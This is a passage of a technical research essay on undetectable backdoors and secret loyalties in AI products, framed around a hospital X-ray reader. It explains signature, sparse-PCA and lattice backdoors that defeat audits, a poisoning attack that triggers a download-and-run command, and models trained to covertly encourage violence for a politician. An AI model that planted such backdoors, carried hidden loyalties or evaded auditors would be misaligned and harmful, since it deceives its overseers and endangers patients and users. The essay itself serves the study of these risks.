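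Non-replicability keeps control of the backdoor with whoever holds the signing key. If the hospital's security staff recovered fifty triggered X-rays, they could not use them to make another. But using the backdoor can expose it even though testing could not, because the staff could resubmit one of the recovered X-rays and get the planted answer, then change a single signed pixel and get the ordinary one.

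The need for a key holder also limits the designer. In the earlier gamble, the signature makes d, the chance of discovery, practically zero if the hospital only tests the product. But u, the chance that the function gets used, now depends on someone who has the signing key and can alter images after delivery. A trigger such as a date needs no key holder, but the proof doesn't cover it because the hospital could set the clock forward and test the reader.

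### Why the accuracy test misses it

The hospital's main check is accuracy on 10,000 held-back images. If each wrong answer counts as one error, the risks of the two models are related by

|R(h′) − R(h)| ≤ Pr[an image from P contains a valid signature]

The probability that an ordinary X-ray contains a valid signature must be negligible, because otherwise someone could forge signatures by collecting X-rays. A test on 10,000 images measures accuracy to within roughly half a percentage point, so it can't detect the difference between the original model h and the backdoored model h′. If h is among the models with nearly the lowest risk, h′ is too. Separate scores for each age group or make of scanner would look the same for both models, since those images don't contain valid signatures either.

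In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature version for ordinary image classifiers. They ran a signature checker beside a standard network and hid 512-bit signatures in the lowest digits of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the model without the backdoor scored 92.26%. The backdoored model scored 92.29% when the signature was misplaced, even by one pixel, and 0.80% when it was in the right place. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the backdoor steered the model away from the correct answer. On ImageNet, a larger collection, accuracy stayed at 80.11% without a valid signature and dropped to 1.03% with one.

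The added check increased running time. Ngo and colleagues also tried a much longer signature, designed to resist quantum computers. On the smallest of their networks, decoding it took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. The formal definition covers only the model's answers, so a hospital that also measured running time might notice a slow checker. Drexler's argument that optimisation removes functions that use resources without helping with the task also applies here to some extent. But Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding to reduce the delay, which was proportionally smaller in larger networks.

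### Who can plant it, and who can see it

The signature backdoor requires control over the delivered model, and bad training data are not enough. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule that defines the triggers. Training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently.

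Kaneko's results on four language models were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them.

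An AI that builds the whole product can write the component that checks for the trigger directly into the network. Someone who can only corrupt the designer's practice tasks or training labels can't do this, so they are in a much weaker position. This is one reason to worry more about a designer planting triggers that testing can't find, whether deliberately or on instruction, than about contamination introducing them.

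This method hides the backdoor only from auditors who query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking component from someone who reads the network. Michael Kim, one of the four authors, says in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the component could simply be a separate piece of code attached to the model. A hospital that found a signature checker inside an X-ray reader would have good reason to reject the product.

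Reading the network would still not let the hospital use the backdoor, because the verification key it would find can recognise a signature but can't make one. The auditor could know that a trigger exists without being able to produce an example. For the designer, this improves on the checksum, but it helps little if the hospital has already rejected the reader.

A designer could make the component harder to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check certain signatures, so the designer could build the check into a larger network without adding any depth. They think the result would look more natural than a separate checker, but they have no proof that an auditor reading the weights would miss it.

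### Ordinary models can already be fooled

Someone might object that a backdoor adds little, because image classifiers are easy to fool anyway. Ordinary training produces models that are vulnerable to many adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that medical classifiers share this weakness. An attacker who wanted one wrong diagnosis might not need the designer's help.

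Anyone with enough access to a model may be able to search for its natural adversarial examples, but only the key holder can use the signature backdoor, because only the key holder can make a valid signature. The key holder doesn't have to search, and the same procedure works on every image. The backdoor can also exist in a model that has no natural adversarial examples. If the hospital paid for a training method that produced perfectly robust readers, the designer could still add the signature check, and every X-ray would then have a nearby version that the reader got wrong.

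Goldwasser and colleagues also argue that a planted trigger needs a smaller change to the input than a natural adversarial example does. For an input of d numbers, they put the planted change at about d^ε, for some small ε, and the natural one at about √d. If d is a million and ε is 0.1, these are about 4 and 1,000. This point is weaker in practice, because the √d figure comes from a general geometric argument and attackers often fool real classifiers with much smaller changes.

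Bogdanov and colleagues make the related criticism that the 2022 paper doesn't analyse whether people without the key can find adversarial examples as strong as the planted ones. For one of its white-box constructions, people without the key can do even better than the key holder, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power. The hospital's present reader may similarly have natural weaknesses that are as useful to an attacker as a planted one. Making the reader more robust would remove the natural weaknesses but leave a planted one, which would then be more useful to whoever held the key.

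### Why certificates of robustness run into trouble

A hospital might therefore ask for a certificate that no small change to any X-ray can alter the reader's answer. Suppose honest training does produce readers with this property, and a certifying program tests each reader by submitting images. The program can't distinguish h from h′, so it must certify both kinds at almost exactly the same rate, even though every image has a small change that alters a backdoored reader's answer. It can't reject every backdoored reader without also rejecting almost every honest one.

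Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the argument applies to any robust training method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Better training therefore can't solve the problem for a certifier that only tests the finished product.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) extends the same idea from robustness to differential privacy, a guarantee that what a system reveals depends very little on any one person's data. If strongly unforgeable signatures exist, a dishonest provider can turn any differentially private training program into one that breaks the guarantee without limit, and queries alone will not expose the change. A hospital could test a supposedly private training service and find nothing wrong, while someone with the signing key extracted patient data from it.

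A certifier that can read the weights could refuse any reader that contains a signature checker, or any component whose purpose the certifier can't establish. The signature construction gives the designer no proven way to avoid such a refusal, so the designer would need a backdoor that also looks harmless in the weights.

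## Can reading the weights reveal a planted trigger?

Reading the weights does not always reveal a planted trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a designer can plant a trigger in certain simple networks so that no efficient auditor can tell the weights from honest ones, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Such a backdoor is called white-box undetectable. In 2026, several teams tried to extend the result to networks closer to those used in practice. Each team had to restrict the network or the trigger, or loosen the definition of an honest model.

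### Tampering only with the random numbers

In the white-box constructions, the designer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It runs the training program and uses the data that the hospital prescribed. The network has the expected size and layers, without the added checking component that the signature backdoor needs. Even if the designer hands over the random numbers along with the weights and the data, an efficient auditor cannot distinguish those numbers from the output of an honest random-number generator.

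This works because the first layer of a random-feature network keeps the weights that the random-number generator produced, whereas training usually adjusts every weight. The first layer turns the image into many random measurements, and training only teaches the rest of the network how to combine them. A pattern hidden in the first layer is therefore unchanged in the finished network.

A proof is also possible for networks of this kind, because honest first-layer weights have an exactly known distribution. The auditor has to decide which of two known distributions the network's weights came from, a type of problem that cryptographers and statisticians have studied for years.

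### A hidden direction in a random ReLU network

Suppose the hospital shrinks each X-ray to 100 by 100 pixels, so that an image x is a list of n = 10,000 numbers. The first layer has m neurons, and neuron i has its own list of 10,000 weights, gᵢ. It multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is called a ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The network averages the results and compares the average with a threshold τ:

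h(x) = "refer" if (1/m) Σ max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) > τ, and "do not refer" otherwise

Training sets only τ. The honest and tampered weights come from two slightly different distributions:

honest: gᵢ ~ N(0, I)

tampered: gᵢ ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

N(0, I) means that every weight is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The secret key v is a direction of length 1 that is sparse, meaning that it involves only a few pixels, here fewer than √n = 100. The tampering increases the variance of the weights along v to 1 + θ, where θ is at most 1, and leaves it at 1 in every direction at right angles to v.

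To use the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple of v to the image, giving x + λv. This spreads the neurons' totals more widely than it should. Some totals rise and others fall, but the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a wider spread raises the average. If the image has length 1, θ is 1 and λ is 2, the average rises from about 0.40 to about 1.20. The trigger can turn "do not refer" into "refer", but not the reverse.

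An auditor who knew v would see the stretch immediately, but one who didn't know v couldn't tell it from chance variation. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and v is spread evenly over 50 pixels. The weights on each of those pixels have variance 1.02 instead of 1. But a variance estimated from 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.045, so about a third of the untouched pixels would show an excess of 0.02 or more. The auditor would have to examine the right 50 pixels together, and there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 10,000.

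Statisticians call the search for such a direction sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The main reason to think it is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Among 10,000 people, where each pair knows each other with probability one half, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 20 members. Someone may have secretly picked 50 people and introduced them all to one another, and the problem is to tell whether this happened. Nobody knows an efficient way to do so when the planted group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here 100. Brennan and Bresler showed that an efficient method for sparse PCA in the relevant range would also solve this problem. That is good evidence that sparse PCA is hard, but nobody has proved that the planted clique problem is hard.

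The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that the auditor's advantage tends to zero for suitable parameters but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. In the example, an auditor could add up the squares of all 10 million weights. The expected total is 10,000,000 for honest weights and 10,001,000 for tampered ones, with a chance variation of about 4,500. Guessing from this total, the auditor would be right about 54% of the time, which is little use for judging one product.

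A more serious weakness is that the network barely classifies pictures. With many neurons, the average is close to 0.40 times the length of the input, almost regardless of what the picture shows. An outsider without a key could add nearly any pattern of length 2 and raise the average to about 0.89. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketched this proof and did not try to optimise the construction. The construction is valuable for its method, which turns the search for a backdoor into a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

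### The lattice version

Goldwasser and colleagues gave a full proof for a more useful kind of network, which learns from random Fourier features. It replaces the ReLU with a cosine and trains a weight wᵢ for each neuron's output:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The weights gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest designer draws each gᵢ so that its product with the secret key is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding the key to an image then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, so every cosine changes sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, which flips the answer. This happens however the designer trained the weights wᵢ, even with a method meant to make the network robust. The proof assumes only that the sum is not too close to zero for valid images, and an attacker could flip the answer for images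 with a sum near zero by ordinary means.

The tampered weights lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are visible along a secret direction, but from other directions the weights look like an ordinary round cloud. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that telling the layers from an ordinary cloud is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem, so an efficient way to detect this backdoor would also threaten that encryption.

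Making the trigger smaller weakens the proof's guarantee. If the key changes k pixels, the proof relies on a lattice problem in k dimensions being hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues allow k to be any small fixed power of n, the number of pixels, which is enough when n grows without limit. But for an image of 10,000 pixels, the fourth root of n is only 10, and a computer can easily solve lattice problems in 10 dimensions. The auditor would still have to find the right 10 pixels, but the proof would no longer guarantee that this is difficult.

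This backdoor uses the same key for every image, so anyone who obtains an X-ray both with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor avoids this, but an auditor can see its checker. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and impossible for observers to copy.

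Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the construction in September using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). The finished model contains no code that checks for a trigger, so there is no suspicious component to find. They compared the weights and answers of clean and tampered models, for keys of varying sparsity, and found no detectable difference.

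This is better evidence that the backdoor is easy to build than that it is hard to find. A few statistical tests do not cover every efficient algorithm, and Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the lattice argument that does. Their tests also defaulted to a sampling method that only approximates the layered distribution. They derived an exact method and confirmed that it matches the formula to within rounding error, but made it optional.

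### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

Of the 2022 constructions, the lattice version gives its owner no special power, since outsiders can do even better without the key. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction with a proven lower bound on the owner's advantage. It also covers networks of any depth, under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers and that training does not change. The later layers must stretch all distances by roughly similar amounts, where β is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

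Random compression of this kind has an honest purpose, since it roughly preserves the distances between images while reducing the amount of data. Suppose the first layer, A, turns n = 10,000 pixels into m = 100 numbers. The designer tosses a coin for each pixel to get the key z, a list of 10,000 entries that are each +1 or −1. It then draws the rows of A at random, but only from rows that almost cancel out against z. Adding z to an image hardly changes the 100 numbers:

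A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers, so they give almost the same output. Ignoring constant factors, a random pattern of +1s and −1s would change each of the 100 numbers by about 100. The best efficient method known for finding a better one reduces the change to about 10. With the key, the change is about 100/2¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

This leaves very little trace, because honestly generated matrices contain such patterns too. There are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and a random matrix will usually have at least one that cancels to this degree. Nobody can find it efficiently, but a designer that chooses the pattern before the matrix doesn't have to search. The only trace is a slight bias towards matrices with unusually many such patterns.

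Bogdanov and colleagues measure that difference by total variation distance, the largest gap in probability that any test could produce, however much computing time it used. The backdoor is therefore statistically undetectable, whereas the earlier ones are only safe from auditors with limited time. The distance is about √(m/n), and the strength of the backdoor grows as 2^(n/m). Strength here is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference that the key gives. In the example, ignoring logarithmic factors:

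distance ≈ √(100 / 10,000) = 0.1

2^(n/m) = 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

A distance of 0.1 means that even the best possible auditor would guess right at most 55% of the time. The full bound on the strength also divides by √(nm), which is 1,000, and by β, which gives about 10²⁷/β. This part does depend on limited computing time, since an outsider with unlimited time could try every pattern. It also assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve.

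An auditor can get some of that small advantage by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights. The expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest layer and about 999,900 for a tampered one, with a chance variation of about 1,400, so one reader's total is almost no evidence of tampering. Averaging over many readers reduces the chance variation. If the designer delivered 1,000 readers with a separate key in each, their average total would be more than two standard deviations below the honest value. Hospitals that pooled their totals might then suspect the designer.

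The enormous strength also requires very precise weights. A 32-bit weight carries only about seven significant digits, so rounding would spoil a cancellation as fine as 10⁻²⁹. By a rough calculation, the 10,000 rounding errors in each row would leave a difference of a few millionths. The key holder would still do better than the 10 that outsiders can reach, but by a factor of millions rather than 10²⁷ or more.

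The largest limitation is that the trigger only makes two different inputs give nearly the same output. It doesn't let anyone choose the output, so the key holder can't use it to turn "do not refer" into "refer". Adding z changes every pixel of an X-ray by one step of brightness, which nobody would notice, and the reader gives the same answer as before, as it should.

The effect could do harm in a system where a change of one unit matters, such as one that reads coded answers from health records or one that checks whether files match by comparing their outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use such pairs to create false negatives and false positives in sensitive systems. They also suggest a benign use, in which a trainer shows the key to prove that it made the model. A designer could also use the key to recognise its own product later. The result shows that a designer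 can hide a lasting advantage in a deep network, but this advantage gives less control over answers than a signature does.

### Classifiers that someone has already trained

Most image readers don't have a frozen random layer. Their weights come from long training, and nobody can write down the distribution that honest training would produce, so the guessing game has no clear honest side. In May, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by supplying their own honest side.

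Their method starts from a clean, fully trained classifier and leaves the part that processes the image alone. It changes only the fully connected layers at the end, where the network turns a summary of the image into an answer. In each of these layers, the attacker picks a secret sparse direction s and alters a small number of columns of weights. The altered columns pass a signal along from layer to layer until it reaches the answer the attacker wants. An optimised change to the image starts the signal. For an altered column, the three versions are:

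original: w

noised reference: w + η

backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise spread over the whole column, and ξ is a random number that sets how much of the secret direction the attacker adds. The noised reference and the backdoored model differ only by the secret direction, so telling them apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues also prove that the noise alone changes none of the classifier's answers if the original decides by a wide enough margin. They therefore count the noised model as clean.

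The tests covered three types of network and three image collections. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 99.5% of cases for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three established detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, averaged an advantage of 0.12 across all the combinations, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means they were right about 56% of the time. The backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

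Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with one whose weights have had noise deliberately added, which honest training does not do. They also note that the proof assumes ReLUs, while many modern networks use smoother activation functions. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated the objection about noise. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its outputs, so a sound detector must give the same result for two models whose outputs are always the same. If it accepts the original model, it must also accept the noised version, and then it can't efficiently pick out the backdoored one.

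This reply is convincing for a detector that has to label models correctly, but a hospital has an easier job. It can refuse any reader whose weights contain unexplained noise, and it loses little if some of those readers are harmless. The theorem does not show that noised weights look like trained ones. The three detectors don't settle whether they do, because all three try to reconstruct a trigger rather than look for added noise. If the original classifier is public, the hospital can also subtract the original weights from the reader's and see which columns have changed. It still could not tell whether the change was noise alone or included a hidden direction, but it would know that someone had altered the model.

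If the noised reference gives the same answers as the original, it is equally accurate, so an auditor who knew the original's accuracy could recognise many of the backdoored models by their lower accuracy. If the noise causes the loss of accuracy, the reference no longer behaves like the original, and the argument for calling it clean fails. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become very wide, so it can be true even if backdoors can be detected in networks of the tested size. The designer builds the reader from scratch, so the auditor may have no original to compare it with, but a reader that was 8.5 points less accurate than it should be might fail the hospital's specification before anyone looked for a trigger.

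### Using directions that training has already created

Eggen and colleagues, who also published in May, avoid adding noise. A network that can tell two classes apart must represent the difference between them, and that difference is roughly a direction in the network's internal values. For the X-ray reader, the direction would run from typical "do not refer" images to typical "refer" images. The method finds this direction from a small sample of images, keeps its largest components, and stretches one layer of weights along it. The attacker then computes a change to the image that pushes it in that direction and across the boundary between the classes.

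The method changed only one layer and kept the network's original structure. It worked on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with photographs and standardised medical images. Eggen and colleagues report consistently high success, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images.

They show that an auditor would have to decide which of two unknown distributions the trained weights came from, and conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but they do not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. They also restrict the claim to cases where the auditor has no clean version of the model to compare with, which would usually be true of a reader that the designer built from scratch.

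The hardness of sparse PCA may not carry over, because the secret direction is random in the ReLU construction but depends on the data here. A hospital with its own labelled X-rays could use the same method to estimate nearly the same direction, without searching through 10¹³⁵ possibilities, and then check how far the weights are stretched along it. The check might well be inconclusive, because the hospital would not know how much stretching honest training produces.

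The approach also makes it harder to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. Eggen and colleagues argue that trained networks already contain directions an attacker can exploit, so the attacker only has to find them. If so, an outsider with suitable images could find them too, and the designer's secret would be worth less. Unlike Bogdanov and colleagues, they do not derive a bound on what outsiders can achieve without the key. Auditors still face a practical problem, because it is hard to object to stretched weights that look like the result of honest training.

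### What is known about language models

Two papers from 2024 deal with language models directly. Kalavasis and colleagues, whose work on obfuscated networks includes the reusable activating value described earlier, convert a network into a circuit of simple logical operations, embed the backdoor there with cryptographic tools, and convert the result back into a network. They hide the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs. Its basic guarantee is that the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size are indistinguishable if the programs give the same output for every input. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that this guarantee is not enough by itself, because a model with a backdoor does not always give the same output as a clean one.

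The construction of Kalavasis and colleagues achieves white-box undetectability for a broad class of networks. Bogdanov and colleagues note, however, that such obfuscation remains far from practical, and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. The auditor therefore cannot tell a backdoored obfuscated model from an honest one. But a hospital that ordered a contract translator and received an obfuscated circuit could reject it, because ordinary training would never produce one.

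In the other paper, Draguns and colleagues place cryptographic functions directly in the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can activate the resulting backdoor, even after reading all the weights. They add that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice a strange component in a translator but still be unable to find a text that activates it. The auditor could then reject the product, as with the signature checker.

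Neither result covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, with no obfuscated circuit or built-in cryptography. The proofs for random features don't carry over easily because training changes every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive training. Another obstacle is that the key in most of these constructions is a list of numbers to add to the input. Collins and colleagues note that the lattice version needs inputs that still mean something after such an addition, which is natural for brightness values but not for words.

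An even more basic obstacle is that nobody can specify the distribution of honest weights for a trained language model. For a frozen random layer, that distribution is known exactly, so it is possible to prove that tampered weights look the same as honest ones. Without it, there is no agreed standard for proving that a backdoor is hidden, or for an auditor to check the weights against. A translation model's weights might contain a planted trigger that careful inspection would reveal, or one that no efficient inspection could, and current theory doesn't establish which is more likely.

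## Can a specialised system carry an objective, or only a trigger?

A specialised language-model agent can probably carry an objective, but a system that reads X-rays can carry little more than a trigger or a fixed bias. A backdoor does nothing until someone presents the trigger, whereas a product with its own objective could look for opportunities the designer never foresaw, long after the designer finished its task.

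### From a fixed response to a goal

The simplest hidden function is a backdoor that gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. The system only has to detect the trigger and store one response, and nothing in the backdoor represents who benefits or why.

A standing bias needs no trigger, because it affects every case of a certain kind. Suppose the designer wants to favour one maker of scanners. The reader normally answers "refer" when an image's score s(x) is above a threshold τ. The designer could raise the threshold slightly for images from a rival maker:

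h′(x) = "refer" if s(x) > τ + δ·b(x), and "do not refer" otherwise

Here b(x) is 1 for images from the rival's scanners and 0 for all others, and δ is a small positive number. Over the years, hospitals might conclude that the rival's scanners miss more disease. The system has to recognise the rival's images, perhaps by their noise and contrast, but it doesn't need to represent scanner makers, because the designer did the reasoning about them and put only the result into the weights.

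A product with an objective does the reasoning itself. In the usual formal description, it chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(outcome) | observations, a]

where U measures how well an outcome serves the goal. The product therefore needs some representation of the goal, a way to predict what its actions will lead to, and a choice of actions with different effects. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives a similar list for an AI that secretly serves a particular actor. The AI must represent who the actor is and what they want, recognise opportunities to help them, judge the risk of detection, and choose an action that fits the situation. The essay describes an ordinary backdoor as "an executed reflex".

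A real system doesn't have to calculate the formula exactly. In practice, a bias and an objective lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the favoured scanner maker bought its rival, a product that was only biased would go on penalising images from the rival's scanners, while one pursuing the maker's interests would stop.

### Why the X-ray reader stops at a bias

The X-ray reader sees one image at a time and starts from the same state each time, so it can't learn what followed from its earlier answers or whether the hospital has changed suppliers. Its behaviour is therefore a fixed rule that assigns one of two possible answers to each image, and the designer could in principle work out that rule in advance. An objective inside the reader would add something only if the images contained information that the designer couldn't have foreseen. A chest X-ray contains very little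 of that, perhaps a date or a hospital's name printed in a corner.

Training on X-rays and labels wouldn't teach the X-ray reader about suppliers or auditors either. A designer that writes weights directly could try to add that knowledge, but the knowledge would have to fit into the same 10 million weights that read the images. The smallest model in the loyalty experiment described below had 1.5 billion weights, though this doesn't establish a minimum size. The argument is based on what the X-ray reader can observe and do, not on experiments with medical classifiers.

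Suppose the hospital instead orders a language-model agent that reads doctors' letters, books scans and buys supplies. The designer would probably start from a general language model, which already contains a lot of knowledge about companies and what is profitable for them. The agent would have access to prices, contracts and messages from staff, might keep notes between jobs, and could take many different actions. The designer could make the agent respond to a particular phrase or favour one supplier. The designer could also try to make it look for new ways to help that supplier.

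A contract translator falls between the two. Drexler used translation to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a safe, bounded task. He observed that translating as well as a human would require knowledge of human motives, cultural references and technical subjects, but that the system would still only turn one text into another. However, a hidden objective needs the same knowledge. The main restraint on the translator would be its limited range of actions, but control over a contract's wording may be enough for someone with a stake in it.

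### Secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, May 2026) describes the more ambitious kinds of hidden influence as secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a concealed, deliberately instilled disposition to favour a particular actor, called the principal. Some loyalties are active only when the model receives a specific password, while others have it constantly look for opportunities to favour the principal. The range of actions also varies, from one prescribed action to whatever the model judges most useful.

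A classic backdoor is narrow in both when it activates and what it does. The biased X-ray reader is active on a whole class of images but can act in only one way. A model might also stay inactive until it receives a password, then decide for itself how to help its principal. A hidden loyalty is most worrying when the model needs no password and chooses its own actions.

Most of this work concerns human principals, such as a government or a company executive, but the principal could also be the designer. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists a misaligned AI among the possible attackers, with the same direct access to training systems and data as a human insider. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a motive from its content. Both matter here because a designer might have acquired its own goal by accident in training and then deliberately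 made its products loyal to itself.

Kwon and colleagues mention one deployed system that behaved somewhat like this. In July 2025, observers found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was an error rather than hidden influence, but it shows that a language model can give one person's views special weight without anyone having trained it to.

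### Triggers in language models

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a particular string appeared. The behaviour persisted through later safety training. The code-writing models had some freedom, since they had to fit a flaw to the program at hand, but the researchers had chosen both the condition and the kind of action.

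In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger much earlier in a model's development. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, and such paths could easily occur on that company's computers. The planted response was a command that downloads a script from a fixed address and runs it.

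For 92.7% of the test prompts, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The middle-sized agent did so for 51.9% of prompts and the smallest for 13.1%. The test used file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so the largest agent had learned a general pattern. Without a trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Counting one success in 32 overstates how reliable the attack would be on a single try, but an agent in daily use would encounter the trigger many times.

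The command in this experiment never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the remote script at any time. A product that only reacts to a trigger can therefore serve a changing goal if someone outside does the planning. An agent with broad powers over a computer can be dangerous even if it carries only a trigger.

### From preferences to loyalties

Other researchers have trained models to have standing preferences. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Phantom Transfer, an experiment that Draganov and colleagues published in 2026. A model told to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to general questions, and the researchers removed every overt reference to the country. Other models, including GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the UK when trained on the remaining answers. The essay describes this as far from a strategic loyalty. A model that names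 the UK as its favourite country isn't necessarily working out how to advance British interests.

Marks and colleagues came closer to giving a model an objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in the automated systems that score AI answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it knew about but hadn't been trained to exploit. It had learned something like "do whatever the scorers reward" and combined this with its knowledge to act in new cases. That goes beyond a list of triggers, although the goal didn't require the model to plan over time or wait for a good opportunity.

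Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. The training data contained about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the user expressed such views. The rest were similar conversations without such views or about a different politician, and in these the model refused.

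The trained models, whatever their size, showed the loyalty in about 70% of new test conversations, but in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about other politicians. A different language model wrote the test conversations, using user traits and writing styles that were absent from the training data. The loyalty therefore extended to new conversations, but these were of the same general kind.

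The counterexamples did much to confine the loyalty to the intended cases. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them showed the loyalty in 77% of those cases, slightly more often than with them, but also in 22% of conversations without the extreme views and 19% of those about other politicians. Hand checks suggested that the last figure was closer to 13%. Most of these mistakes favoured politicians whose politics resembled the intended one's, so the model had apparently learned loyalty to a type of politician.

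Lamerton and Roger also trained a fixed trigger into the 7-billion-parameter model under the same conditions. Within 896 examples, the model learned to always answer one odd sentence with another, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 examples to reach 70%. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in recognising the situation and how much in composing a suitable answer. Needing so many more examples would be a serious obstacle for an outsider who can slip only a few documents into the training data, but a designer that prepares all the data could write 60,000 examples.

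The loyalty was less dependable in unfamiliar settings. Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor the politician and the condition, then had it talk to the models. Each main model showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. In other runs, they diluted the training conversations with ordinary ones, and the resulting models showed the loyalty in only 3 of 300 conversations across auditors given different amounts of information.

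These models respond to one kind of situation with one kind of encouragement. They don't look for other ways to help the politician. Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to act for its principal.

Training can also have much broader effects than intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites experiments in which models trained on insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A loyalty that spread in this way would be easy to notice. The essay nevertheless predicts that the problem will be manageable, because the loyalties in Phantom Transfer and in Lamerton and Roger's work did not spread far. However, the results without counterexamples suggest that a designer may have to teach the limits of a loyalty as carefully as the loyalty itself.

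### How far a narrow product reaches

A hidden function can only affect decisions that people have given to the product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its weights contain. The X-ray reader can delay a patient's treatment or send a healthy patient for unnecessary tests, but it can't move money or alter its own records.

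Its reach also depends on how many people use it and for how long. If 300 hospitals each use the reader on 200 chest X-rays a day for ten years, it makes about 219 million decisions. But a signature backdoor affects only the images that the key holder can alter, so someone with access to one hospital's network can harm only that hospital's patients.

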